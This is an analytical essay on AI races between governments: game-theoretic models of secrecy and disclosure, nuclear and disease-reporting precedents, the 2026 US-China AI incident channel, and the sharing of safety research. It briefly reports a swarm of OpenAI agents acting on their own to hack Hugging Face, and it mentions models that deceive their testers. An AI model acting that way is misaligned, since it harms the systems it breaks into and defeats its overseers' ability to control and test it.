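Decisiveness probably changes during a race. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the atomic bomb as an example. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could tell how much an extra year of effort would achieve. At that stage, American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on nuclear fission. By 1942 the uncertainty had shrunk enough for the United States to forecast when it would have a bomb, and it was spending heavily on the project. It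 later carried out the first test even though the physicist Edward Teller and others still worried the explosion might ignite the atmosphere.

If AI develops in the same way, governments should exchange capability figures early, while a small lead is worth little. They may not want each other's figures until later, when exchanging them is more dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues warned in 2023 that hype about language models could make governments think the race was more decisive than it was. Their judgment that it was less decisive relied on experts who thought human-level AI was decades away, so it may no longer hold.

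Their states also choose only once and can't make agreements. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms can speed up or slow down at any time, and the risk grows as the best AI gets further ahead of safety research. The firms can sometimes hold each other to a safe pace. But if each can hide its best systems until it deploys them, a firm that exceeds that pace can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts, which makes doing so more attractive. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. If they do, openness about capabilities could be harmful in an unrestrained race but necessary for a pact to slow down.

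### When the loser can also cause a disaster

So far, the analysis has considered only the winner's precautions. But a race usually involves tests along the way, and a losing state's test can also go wrong, so Emery-Xu and colleagues let overall safety depend partly on the loser's safety level. In the fully decisive example where nobody knows any capability, giving the winner and loser equal weight lowers each state's safety level from 0.8 to 0.44 and raises the chance of disaster from 20 to 56 per cent.

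The reason is that safety has become a public good, which benefits everyone no matter who provides it. A state's precautions always slow it down, but if it loses, they only make its rival's victory safer, and with an enmity of 0.9 it hardly values that. Emery-Xu and colleagues see the same pattern in air pollution. Countries have cut sulphur emissions much more than nitrogen oxide emissions, and the researchers cite the explanation that a country keeps more of the benefit when it cuts its own sulphur.

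This result differs from the variant of the RAND model in which a second racer added to the danger and so had more reason to hold back, because Emery-Xu and colleagues keep the total weight of precautions fixed. As the loser's precautions count for more, the winner's count for less. If a careless loser created a danger on top of the winner's, each state would have slightly more reason to be careful. Accidents in AI development seem closer to this second case, since one laboratory's mistake doesn't make another laboratory's mistake less dangerous.

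Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider what happens when some states care more than others do about avoiding disasters. They suggest that democracies care more, by analogy with the care democracies take to avoid casualties in war. In their model, a democracy takes fewer precautions when its rival is an autocracy than when its rival is another democracy, because it expects the autocracy to cut corners.

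### Four historical races

Emery-Xu and colleagues use four historical cases to illustrate how secrecy and openness affect risk, one for each combination of a small or large capability gap and private or public information. They expect high risk when the gap is large and secret or small and public, and low risk otherwise.

Emery-Xu and colleagues use the race to build intercontinental missiles as an example of a large, secret gap. In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead and might have hundreds of missiles by 1959. The United States hurried to build its own, then learned in 1961 that it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Its haste fits the model, in which a state that thinks it is weak takes risks. But according to the model, learning of their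 large lead should have made the Americans relax, and by 1965 they had more than 1,000 missiles. The number of missiles is also a poor measure of how many precautions anyone took, and Emery-Xu and colleagues themselves distinguish races for new technology from competitions to build more of an existing weapon.

They suggest that the Soviet Union could have prevented this race by credibly sharing its capabilities. That may be true, but doing so would have revealed that it had very few missiles, which Khrushchev wanted to hide.

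Sputnik, the first satellite, fits the theory better. President Eisenhower had given the American satellite programme low priority while his government underestimated Soviet progress. The public launch in October 1957 showed how far the Soviet Union had got, and Eisenhower raised the programme's priority. After a failed attempt in December, the United States put a satellite into orbit in January 1958. Public evidence that the two sides were close had led the United States to speed up. But a failed satellite launch endangers few people, and Emery-Xu and colleagues accept that the space race was less risky than many others.

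The paper uses South Africa as its case of a small gap and a successful secret. South Africa assembled its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and had six by 1990, and its secrecy set off no race. But the hostile leaders in this case are the United States and the Soviet Union, which had thousands of warheads each. Neither would have thought that South Africa was catching up, even if it had known about all six weapons. According to the paper, South Africa kept its weapons secret to avoid isolation and retaliation. The case therefore shows that secrecy can protect a weapons programme from outside pressure, but not that it prevents a race when the gap is small.

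Finally, under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty most states have given up nuclear weapons, including some that have the skills to build them, such as Argentina and Brazil. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that these states don't race because everyone can see how far behind they are. But they also mention that members receive civilian nuclear technology and would risk severe retaliation if they tried to build a bomb. Either incentive could keep a country from racing even if it were close behind.

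The cases therefore support the general idea that governments react to what they believe about a rival's progress. They don't test whether openness becomes harmful at high decisiveness, because all four are illustrations and none includes an estimate of m. The missile race and the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, also give reason to doubt that a leader slows down when it learns it is well ahead. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. But the project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war, according to a note in the paper. The model leaves out the momentum that large projects seem to acquire.

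### When would a government reveal its capability?

In these models the states can't choose how much they know about each other. Real governments can decide what to publish.

In the fully decisive example, both states would prefer openness when their capabilities are far apart and secrecy when they are close, and so would anyone else who feared a disaster. If the capabilities are 1.2 and 0.3, making both public raises the leader's payoff from 0.63 to 1 and the laggard's from 0.06 to 0.1. If they are 1.2 and 1.02, it lowers the leader's payoff from 0.63 to 0.2 and the laggard's from 0.06 to 0.02. However, the states can't tell which situation they are in until they have exchanged the figures. A trusted intermediary could look at both figures and publish only large gaps, but then each state would conclude from its silence that the gap was small.

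Outside such a simple model, governments have a strong reason to reveal nothing. In *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War*, Meirowitz and Sartori (2008) study two states that build up their forces, then bargain, and go to war if bargaining fails. They find that states gain from keeping each other uncertain about their exact strength, even though this creates a risk of war. That would explain why governments spend so much on secrecy and so often disagree about who is stronger. On this view, mistaken beliefs about a rival's AI are partly the result of sensible policy on both sides, and goodwill alone would not correct them.

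A government might still reveal a breakthrough to persuade its rival to give up. Most of the research on this concerns companies. *Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race* (Kocourek, 2021) models two firms that each need two breakthroughs to win a patent. A firm that has made the first can publish or withhold verifiable evidence of it, but no firm can fake that evidence. Samsung did something similar when it released a video of a working folding phone without explaining how to make one.

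Whether the news discourages a rival depends on how far the rival has got. Suppose that the patent is worth 1, that effort costs half its square, and that the firms don't discount the future. If each can see the other's progress, Kocourek's equations give these levels of effort:

| Breakthroughs so far | Effort of each firm |
|---|---|
| Neither has one | 0.36 each |
| Only one firm has one | 0.38 for the leader, 0.25 for the laggard |
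| Both have one | 0.67 each |

When a firm reveals a breakthrough, a rival without one slows down, but a rival that has secretly made the same breakthrough works much harder because it learns that the race is close. Another drawback of revealing is that the rival never discloses its own success afterwards. Kocourek finds that firms announce a breakthrough immediately if the research is hard, because the rival probably hasn't made it yet. If the research is easy, they never announce it, and if the difficulty is intermediate, each waits for the other to announce first.

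The firms profit more when disclosure is voluntary than when it is impossible or compulsory. This is an argument against forcing rivals to publish everything, but it is based only on the firms' profits. The model includes no disaster, and the loser misses out only on a patent.

Two papers from 2026, both summarised in Ding's *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026), look more closely at when disclosure deters rivals. Kocourek and Kováč work out when news of progress makes a rival stop its research. Shao, Wu and Zhang point out that reaching a milestone discourages a rival by widening the lead, but also encourages it by proving that the milestone can be reached. They find that firms disclose when the discouragement is stronger. Ding adds that news of a lead discourages a rival only if the lead looks insurmountable, and that a rival speeds up if it thinks it can still catch up. For example,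 OpenAI reported that it started targeted work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

*Corporate R&D Investments Following Competitors' Voluntary Disclosures* (2024) uses data on individual drug trials and finds that some announcements of interim success reduce competitors' investment. Such deterrence seems less likely to work between the United States and China. A drug company that falls behind can move its money to another disease, but a government that thinks its security depends on AI has no comparable alternative. After DeepSeek's quick response to o1, neither country has much reason to think the other's lead is insurmountable, so an announcement would mostly show the rival what was possible. The prize in AI also looks exceptionally large, and Kim and Poggi (2025), in *Strategic Concealment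 in Innovation Races*, find that very large rewards for winning discourage firms from disclosing their breakthroughs.

The remaining motive is reassurance. Debs and Monteiro (2013) show in *Known Unknowns* that states stay at peace if they can see each other's military investments perfectly, because the threat of preventive war deters any attempt to gain a sudden advantage. If investments can stay hidden, a state may be tempted to build up in secret and present its rival with the result. The rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence. A government with no secret AI project would therefore benefit from proving that it has none, especially if its rival was considering the sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues describe.

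But it is much harder to prove that a capability doesn't exist. In Kocourek's model, a firm can prove that it has made a breakthrough but can't credibly show that it hasn't. A government has the same difficulty. If it publishes the test scores of its best declared model, its rival will still wonder whether the government is hiding a better one. To settle that question, the government would have to let the rival, or someone the rival trusts, inspect its facilities.

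## When would a government report a danger to its rival?

A government may be able to prove that it has found a danger even if it can't prove that it has no secret AI project. Suppose its scientists discover that a new model can break into hospital computers. If the government showed its rival the evidence, both countries could protect their hospitals. But the warning would also reveal that the government's country has a model this capable, because it couldn't have found the danger without one.

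Anthropic faced this choice in April 2026, when it announced that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in widely used software. It restricted access to the model while it helped defenders fix them. Ding uses the episode to introduce a model of when a laboratory will publish a warning that might make a competitor speed up. The episode proves little, because OpenAI soon expanded a similar programme but had been running it since February. Anthropic also published some of Mythos Preview's test results, so competitors didn't have to guess how advanced it was, whereas in Ding's model a warning proves only that the danger exists and the competitor has to infer the rest.

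### A warning and the rival's response

The model has two laboratories, a sender and a rival. The sender tests its AI and has a 20 per cent chance of finding verifiable evidence of a danger. It also knows whether it is advanced, meaning it has reached a technical milestone that the rival could still match. Advanced projects find dangers more often, so a sender that has found a danger has a 70 per cent chance of being advanced, compared with 10 per cent for a sender that has not.

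Reporting takes work, such as confirming the evidence and removing details that would help attackers. The sender loses between 0 and 12 from this work, with every amount equally likely. In Ding's main example, a warning is worth 4 to the sender, partly because defenders will act on it and partly because somebody rewards the sender for reporting. If the rival speeds up, an advanced sender loses 3 because it had a valuable lead, and any other sender loses 1. A sender that has found no danger has nothing to show, so it stays silent.

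The rival then decides whether to keep to its planned pace or speed up, perhaps by starting a training run early. If it speeds up, it gains 10 if the sender is advanced and nothing otherwise. It also loses 3, or 6 if the danger is real, because rushing is then riskier. Without any news, the rival puts the chance that the sender is advanced at 22 per cent and keeps to its pace. After a warning, speeding up is worthwhile only if that chance is above 60 per cent, since 10 × 0.6 = 6.

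If the sender had to publish every danger it found, the chance would be 70 per cent and the rival would always speed up. A sender that can choose whether to report will consider the probability, x, that the rival speeds up after a warning. An advanced sender reports only if its cost is below 4 − 3x, and any other sender only if its cost is below 4 − x. Advanced senders therefore stay silent more often, and the rival learns less about the sender's progress from a voluntary warning than from a compulsory one.

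This limits how often the rival speeds up. If it always sped up, only 44 per cent of warnings would come from advanced senders, and speeding up wouldn't be worthwhile. If it never did, the share would be 70 per cent, and speeding up would be worthwhile. The two laboratories' choices are in equilibrium only when exactly 60 per cent of warnings come from advanced senders, which happens when x is 0.61. At that point, 18 per cent of advanced senders that find a danger report it, compared with 28 per cent of the others. A sender with a reporting cost of 3 would report the danger only if it were not advanced.

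When a warning is worth 1 or less to the sender, there is a second equilibrium in which nobody reports anything, because the rival would take any warning as proof that the sender is advanced and would speed up. Ding argues that this silence shouldn't last. A sender that isn't advanced has the least to fear from a faster rival, so it has the most to gain from speaking first, and the rival should realize this. But two governments that have never exchanged a warning may not reason this way.

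### Why rewards can backfire

In the example, a warning lets defenders cut the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points, but a rival that responds to it by speeding up raises the chance by 4. Warnings therefore reduce the risk if the rival speeds up after fewer than 75 per cent of them. The table shows what happens as the reward for reporting grows. Its first two percentage columns are for senders that have found a danger.

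| Reward | Advanced senders that report | Others that report | Warnings after which the rival speeds up | Change in accident risk (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 5% | 11% | −0.020 |
| 1.7 | 11% | 18% | 38% | −0.039 |
| 3.25 | 18% | 28% | 61% | −0.024 |
| 6.25 | 33% | 50% | 100% | +0.077 |

Without a reward, a government gains from warning its rival only by reducing the risk of an accident that would hurt the government itself. It also bears the burden of reporting and loses if the rival speeds up. It therefore reports only if it expects the risk to fall even after the rival reacts, so unrewarded warnings in the model always make an accident less likely, although few governments issue them.

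A small reward for reporting helps because the sender ignores the harm an accident would do to everyone else, and so reports too seldom. A large reward leads laboratories to publish warnings that do more harm than good. It also draws in more advanced senders, which makes speeding up more attractive to the rival. An official who checked only the published warnings could easily miss the problem. As the reward rises from 1.7 to 3.25, the warnings stay accurate and 60 per cent of them still come from advanced senders, but the rival reacts to many more of them. Ding suggests comparing public warnings with confidential test records that laboratories would have to give to an oversight body.

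### A channel the rival can't see

The sender might instead be able to tell defenders without the rival finding out. Fewer defenders would hear about the danger, so the risk would fall by 2 points instead of 3. With the same reward of 3.25, this confidential report would be worth 3.75 to the sender.

An advanced sender gains an extra 0.25 by going public but loses 3 if the rival speeds up, so it will go public only if x is at most 0.25 / 3, or about 8 per cent. If the rival sped up more often than that, every advanced sender would report confidentially. Public warnings would then come only from senders that weren't advanced, and the rival would have no reason to speed up. So x settles at about 8 per cent, down from 61.

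More senders of both kinds now report. About 31 per cent of advanced senders do, a third of them confidentially, and so do 33 per cent of the others, all publicly. Accident risk falls by 0.159 percentage points instead of 0.024. By the same equations, a confidential channel alone would lower it by 0.125 points, so having both is best in this example. Large rewards also become much less dangerous. If the reward is the same in both channels, raising it doesn't change the 0.25 that an advanced sender gains by going public, so the rival doesn't speed up more often.

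All these figures come from illustrative payoffs that Ding chose. The finding that advanced senders stay silent more often is more robust, because it depends only on the assumption that they lose more when the rival speeds up.

### What changes for governments

A laboratory has little use for a flaw in other people's software, but a government may want to keep one secret. Intelligence agencies use such flaws for spying, and the United States has a formal procedure for deciding which ones to disclose. Warning a rival about a flaw might therefore leave a government worse off, even if the warning revealed nothing about the government's own progress. The government has more reason to report the flaw if criminals could use it against its own country.

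The guarantee that unrewarded warnings reduce the risk is also weaker for governments. Ding notes that it can fail if a warning protects the sender's own users but the rival's haste endangers other people. A government that cares mainly about its own citizens could easily be in that position.

On the other hand, a rival government may already know how advanced the sender's AI is, from spies or from using its public models. A warning then reveals little about the sender's progress, and confirming the danger gives the rival another reason to be careful. So governments should find it easiest to report dangers in models already on sale, and hardest to report dangers in secret projects, where a warning might do the most good.

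The biggest difference is in the confidential channel. Ding's channel works because the rival doesn't know about the report, whereas in a channel between two governments the rival receives it. A private message may keep the details from criminals and other countries, but the recipient can still conclude that the sender is ahead.

An independent third party would fit the model better. It could collect reports from many countries and companies and send out the remedy without naming the source. But if only the United States and China had AI models that could find a certain danger, each would know that any warning it hadn't sent came from the other. The third party could hide the source only if other countries or companies could plausibly have found the same danger. It would also have to be very good at keeping secrets, since one leak to the rival would undo the benefit.

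A direct channel is much better suited to an accident that is already under way. Lim and Kok (2026) recount in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that in July 2026 a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents, acting on their own, hacked Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI. If the agents had broken into a Chinese bank instead, Beijing might have suspected an American attack. The American government would have gained a great deal by saying at once that it was an accident, and would have revealed little, because the Chinese would have seen the attack anyway.

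In 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to tell each other immediately about any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could start a war. The agreement did not require either country to report a weakness that it had merely discovered in its own weapons.

### Nuclear accidents

On 26 April 1986, a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine. The Soviet government began evacuating the nearby town of Pripyat the next day but told other countries nothing. On the morning of 28 April, radiation alarms went off at a Swedish nuclear power station more than 1,000 kilometres away. Sweden asked Moscow for an explanation, and that evening the Soviet news agency reported the accident in a short statement.

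Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident five months later. The convention requires a country to report an accident if radioactive material has crossed or may cross a border in amounts that could affect safety in another country. The country must inform the countries at risk and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) "forthwith", giving the time, place and nature of the accident. It must also name a contact point available at any hour.

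Reporting a nuclear accident causes a government some embarrassment but doesn't help anyone overtake it. Other countries can also detect the radiation, so the government can't hide the accident for long. Both conditions favour reporting, but neither reliably holds for AI. Nobody outside a laboratory can measure a model's tendency to deceive its testers, and a competitor may learn what is possible from news that a model has done something alarming.

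Even for nuclear power, governments have been more willing to report accidents than their causes. At a Vienna meeting in August 1986, Soviet scientists gave a surprisingly detailed account of the Chernobyl disaster, but they put most of the blame on the plant's operators. In 1992 the IAEA's safety advisers revised their account, which had relied on the Soviet one, and gave much more weight to faults in the reactor's design. Soviet specialists had known about some of these faults before the accident. The Soviet Union was still running other reactors of the same type, so admitting a design fault would have cast doubt on all of them. An AI developer would be in the same position if an accident revealed a fault that all its models shared.

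The convention is weakest where military secrets are involved, because it makes reporting nuclear weapons accidents voluntary. In August 2019 an explosion during a weapons test near the Russian village of Nyonoksa killed at least five people and briefly raised radiation levels in a nearby city. American officials believed Russia had been working on a nuclear-powered missile. Russia released few details, and within days several Russian stations in an international monitoring network stopped sending data. A full report would have described the weapon as well as the accident, and Ding's advanced sender faces the same difficulty.

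A legal duty doesn't always produce a report either. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium, and scientists traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia reprocesses nuclear fuel. Russia denied that any accident had happened there. Other countries could use the monitoring data to work out roughly where the cloud had come from, but they couldn't force the Russian government to explain it.

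### Disease outbreaks

In 2002 international rules required countries to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever, so when a new disease, later named SARS, appeared in southern China that November, the government did not have to report it. It informed the World Health Organization (WHO) in February 2003, after about 300 people had fallen ill. In April a military doctor revealed that hospitals in Beijing were treating many more patients than officials had admitted.

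Under the International Health Regulations, as revised in 2005, a country must notify the WHO of an outbreak that meets at least two of four criteria: its effects are serious, it is unusual or unexpected, it could well spread abroad, and it could well lead to limits on travel or trade. The country must do so within 24 hours of assessing the outbreak. The WHO may also act on information from doctors, journalists and other unofficial sources and ask the government to confirm it, so a government can't rely on silence to hide an outbreak.

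The WHO first learned of COVID-19 on 31 December 2019, when its office in China picked up a public notice from the Wuhan health authorities about a cluster of pneumonia cases. It asked the government for details the next day. Chinese laboratories had worked out the virus's genetic sequence by early January, but the authorities had told them not to publish findings without permission. A team in Shanghai released the sequence anyway on 11 January, and officials closed its laboratory the following day. So a government may keep its promise to report that something has happened while withholding the data that others need most.

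Countries that do report a danger can suffer badly for it. In November 2021 South African scientists identified the Omicron variant of the coronavirus, and the government told the world at once. Within days, many countries had banned flights from southern Africa. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that they were punishing the country for being good at detecting new variants. This may make other governments less willing to report similar discoveries. Countries could promise not to impose pointless travel bans after a disease is reported, and others could see whether they kept that promise, but a rival can't credibly promise to ignore what it has learned about another country's AI.

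Virus samples caused a different dispute. By early 2007, Indonesia had stopped sending samples of H5N1 bird flu to the WHO's network of laboratories, although it had more human deaths from the disease than almost any other country. It stopped after learning that an Australian company was using an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine, which Indonesians might not be able to afford. Its health minister argued that poor countries were giving away their viruses and getting nothing in return. The regulations required countries to share information about outbreaks, but they didn't clearly cover samples.

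The dispute led to a new agreement in 2011. Countries send samples of flu viruses that could cause a pandemic to the WHO's laboratories, and companies that use the network help fund it or set aside vaccines and medicines for countries that need them. Governments now have more reason to share, because they can expect some protection in return.

Ding's model partly supports rewards of this kind. A subsidy makes a warning more valuable to the sender without making anyone safer, so a large subsidy can backfire. Better defences increase the sender's benefit and everyone's safety together, so the guarantee for unrewarded warnings still holds.

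The AI counterpart of a virus sample would be a dangerous model itself, or the exact instructions that make it misbehave. Handing over either would enable the recipient to repeat the behaviour, so a country might reasonably refuse unless it shared in the resulting defences. A country that was ahead of the recipient might still refuse even if it did share in them.

### The American-Chinese incident channel

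Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed an official AI dialogue when they met in Beijing in May 2026 but did not set one up. On 20 September, the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York. According to Lim and Kok, Bessent said afterwards that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security.

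Xi visited Washington later that week, and both governments published what they had agreed. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet and the Chinese State Council's text, which match almost word for word. The two countries will hold a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and establish "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese text has "AI", and it promised the next exchange "by November" rather than "in November". Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) lists the AI agreement alongside tariff cuts and the arrival of two giant pandas in Atlanta.

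The texts leave out nearly everything that the nuclear and health rules specify. In *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, Stan (2026) notes that the White House did not define an incident. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) says it is unclear what each side would tell the other. The agreed wording even omits the American proposal's reference to national security.

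| | Nuclear accidents (1986) | Disease outbreaks (2005) | US-China AI channel (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to report | Releases that could affect safety across a border | Outbreaks that meet two of four criteria | "Incidents", with no definition |
| Deadline | Immediately | 24 hours after assessment | None |
| Who receives it | Countries at risk and the IAEA | The WHO | The other government |
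| Contact point | Must answer at any hour | Must answer at any hour | Not announced |

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said that if one country's models were involved in a serious incident, its government could use the channel to warn the other without delay, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". Bessent also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. That could help the channel, because officials who test models in similar ways are more likely to agree on which incidents are serious.

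A week later, just before the next Trump-Xi meeting in Shenzhen, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* reported that neither government had announced who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

Some vagueness may have made the agreement possible, since neither side had to accept a duty that might later embarrass it. But without a trigger or a deadline, a government that says nothing breaks no promise, and its rival can't tell whether it is hiding an incident or has none to report. The missing contact point matters too. Lim and Kok recall that American officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999, after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, told Lim and Kok that agreed contact points, classes of incident and emergency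 procedures would help clarify facts and intentions early in a crisis. Sun thinks the two countries can set these up before they trust each other, because they share the same vulnerabilities.

That seems right for accidents the other side would notice anyway, and preventing misunderstanding is the aim Bessent emphasised. A government is less likely to use the channel to report dangers it has discovered in its own unreleased models. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead. A government that values its lead so highly is like Ding's advanced sender, which has the most to lose when a warning makes the rival speed up.

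Governments would also have to learn of incidents before they could report them. AI companies run the models and would usually be the first to notice a problem, but Lim and Kok observe that the proposed system gives companies no role. A company that feared losing customers or tipping off competitors might keep quiet, whatever its government had promised. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that unless government agencies can evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise a response, support from the two leaders "produces a channel rather than a process".

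The US government is also wary of the international bodies that might handle more sensitive reports. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, wrote after the September summit that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", as Stan reports. An office that passed on warnings without naming their source would have no power over anyone's AI, but it might still face this objection.

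The two governments may not need a new body to handle flaws in ordinary software. A government can tell the company that makes the software, which can then send a patch to users in both countries without revealing who found the flaw. Anthropic did much the same with the flaws that Mythos found, telling those who could fix them before publishing the details. This wouldn't work for a model that deceives its testers or helps someone make a biological weapon, since no software company could fix the danger with a patch.

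## When would a leading country share safety research?

Better ways of training and supervising models might stop them from deceiving their testers, which no patch can do. A country that discovers such a method has to decide whether to share it with its rival. In the early 1960s the United States faced a similar choice over permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. It shared the basic designs with the Soviet Union because both countries wanted to avoid an accidental war. Bucknall and colleagues note that the early devices were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets.

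The leader in AI would also benefit if its rival had fewer accidents, but sharing a safety method might help the rival go faster. In the earlier example of the RAND model, winning is worth 8 more than losing. Suppose that a disaster caused by the rival would lower the leader's payoff by 50, and that sharing a method would make such a disaster 5 percentage points less likely. The leader would gain 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 from the added safety. If the method also raised the rival's chance of winning by 10 points, the leader would lose 0.1 × 8 = 0.8 and should still share. If it raised that chance by 40 points, the leader would lose 3.2 and should not share.

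A leader may also need safety research to advance before it can safely continue. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader races until it is a chosen distance ahead of safety research, then pauses until either that research or the rival catches up. Safety research advances at a fixed rate in the model, but if sharing sped it up, the leader could resume sooner.

### Separating safety from capability

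*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* argues that competing countries should share safety advances that offer little competitive edge, much as Boeing and Airbus cooperate on aviation safety. Bucknall and colleagues examine four areas that might produce such advances. Some work in each area is much safer to share than the rest.

| Area | Easier to share | Harder to share |
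|---|---|---|
| Verification | Ways to prove how much computing power a training run used | Monitoring devices whose design requires detailed knowledge of a country's chips |
| Protocols | Common standards for companies' safety frameworks | Detailed practices that touch on national security |
| Infrastructure | General software for running tests | A shared computing cluster, which someone could use to build a dangerous model |
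| Evaluation | Tests for false or biased answers | Tests of a model's ability to hack |

A test of hacking ability is sensitive partly because a country could use its scores to measure progress toward a better hacking model. In joint work on verification, the danger is instead that one country might hide a flaw in the verification system and later use it to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing these systems in the open and paying people to find flaws.

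They conclude that verification and protocols are the easier areas for rivals. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) is more cautious and suggests that the United States might do best to avoid technical matters and discuss risk management and incident reporting instead. Protocols are safe to share largely because they contain what both sides already know, but for the same reason a rival learns little from them. The methods that would help a rival most are probably those that train a model to behave as intended, which can be the hardest to separate from capability, as reinforcement learning from human feedback showed.

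Governments don't control all of this exchange. According to Bucknall and colleagues, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the main source of foreign co-authors on American AI safety papers and has stayed ahead since, although most of those papers have no foreign co-author.

### When a country that is behind takes the risk

A leading country gains more from making its rival safer if the rival would otherwise deploy something dangerous. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race in which the country that is behind can gamble on a technology it doesn't yet understand.

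Each state's knowledge has a level from 1 to 3. The leader starts at level 2 and the laggard at level 1, and in each period either may move up a level by luck. Each state chooses whether to wait, deploy the most powerful version of the technology it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A state at level 3 can deploy safely and be sure of success. The winner's payoff is 0 and the loser's is minus its enmity, a number between 0 and 1. If there is a disaster, both get −1.

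Suppose the laggard's best version has a 15 per cent chance of winning the race, a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster and a 75 per cent chance of achieving nothing. If the laggard is otherwise sure to lose, its payoff is −enmity if it waits and −(0.1 + 0.75 × enmity) if it deploys once, so deploying is better when its enmity is above 0.4. At an enmity of 0.3, waiting gives −0.3 and deploying gives −0.325, so the laggard waits. At 0.6, waiting gives −0.6 and deploying gives −0.55, so it deploys.

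If the chance of winning were only 2 per cent, the enmity would have to be above 0.83. A laggard is therefore dangerous when it is both hostile and fairly capable. If it might still catch up, its enmity would have to be higher than this simple calculation implies, because it has more to gain by waiting.

If the laggard reaches level 2, it can build a system as powerful as its previous best with a much lower risk of disaster, perhaps 1 per cent. When enmity is high, the race therefore becomes safer once the laggard has caught up. In Armstrong and colleagues' model with public capabilities, catching up makes the race more dangerous, because a close race leads both sides to cut precautions and only the winner can cause a disaster. In the model described here, knowledge makes a state safer as well as stronger, and a state that is behind can still cause a disaster. When enmity is moderate, catching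 up makes the race more dangerous in this model too, because a laggard that had been waiting begins to deploy.

A leader facing a hostile and capable laggard might therefore make itself safer by teaching the laggard. It might instead deploy early, hoping to win before the laggard causes a disaster. Stafford and colleagues warn against using their results as a general case for narrowing or widening gaps, and suggest that reducing enmity may work better.

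### How safer technology can increase the danger

In the initial calculation, the leader assumed that a rival with a safer method would otherwise behave as before. But people sometimes respond to a safety improvement by taking more risks. This is called risk compensation, and states may do it too.

In one of Stafford and colleagues' examples, the cautious version of the technology has a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster each time a level 2 state deploys it. The table shows the chance that the whole race ends in disaster when the leader is one level ahead. That chance follows from the model's rules, assuming the states settle on the safest available equilibrium.

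| Risk each time a state deploys its most powerful version | Overall risk with enmity 0.3 | Overall risk with enmity 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4% | 27% |
| 15% | 16% | 16% |

With an enmity of 0.3 and a 25 per cent risk from the powerful version, both states wait. They deploy only if the laggard catches up, and then they choose the cautious version. Once research cuts the powerful version's risk to 15 per cent, both deploy their most powerful versions immediately, and the overall risk quadruples. Cutting the powerful version's risk almost to 5 per cent would still leave the overall risk above 5 per cent, so improving that version alone would not make the race as safe as it was before.

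With an enmity of 0.6, both states deploy their most powerful versions even at a risk of 25 per cent. They can't become any more reckless, so safer technology means fewer disasters. Sharing safety research is therefore most likely to help when the rivals are hostile, but that is also when a leader is least willing to do it.

Stafford and colleagues advise researchers in some cases to hold back a partial safety improvement until they can reduce the risk substantially. Another option is to make a less powerful version safer, so that states choose it instead. Their example is fully autonomous weapons, which they say major powers had refrained from fielding for fear of killing civilians or escalating a crisis by mistake. A modest improvement might persuade governments that such weapons were safe enough to field. The argument is much weaker for AI products that companies are already selling rather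 than holding back.

### Knowledge in return for restraint

A leader could also ask for something in return. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) studies a bargain in which the laggard stops its own research and the leader shares some of its discoveries with the laggard.

In the model, every discovery brings a state economic benefits, and any discovery might be the decisive one that ends the race. Research costs money and sometimes causes an accident that hurts both states. Under the bargain, the laggard stops its research, and the leader hands over one older discovery each time it makes a new one, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard resumes research, the bargain ends for good and the states go back to competing.

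The leader gains because it is sure to make the decisive discovery first. The laggard gets knowledge without paying for research and avoids repeating the leader's mistakes. Both suffer fewer accidents because only the leader is experimenting.

Whether the bargain holds depends on how far the laggard is behind the leader. In Stafford and Trager's main example, it holds only if the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind. If the laggard is one behind, it has too good a chance of winning to give up. If it is three or more behind, the leader is so likely to win anyway that it stops sharing. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect.

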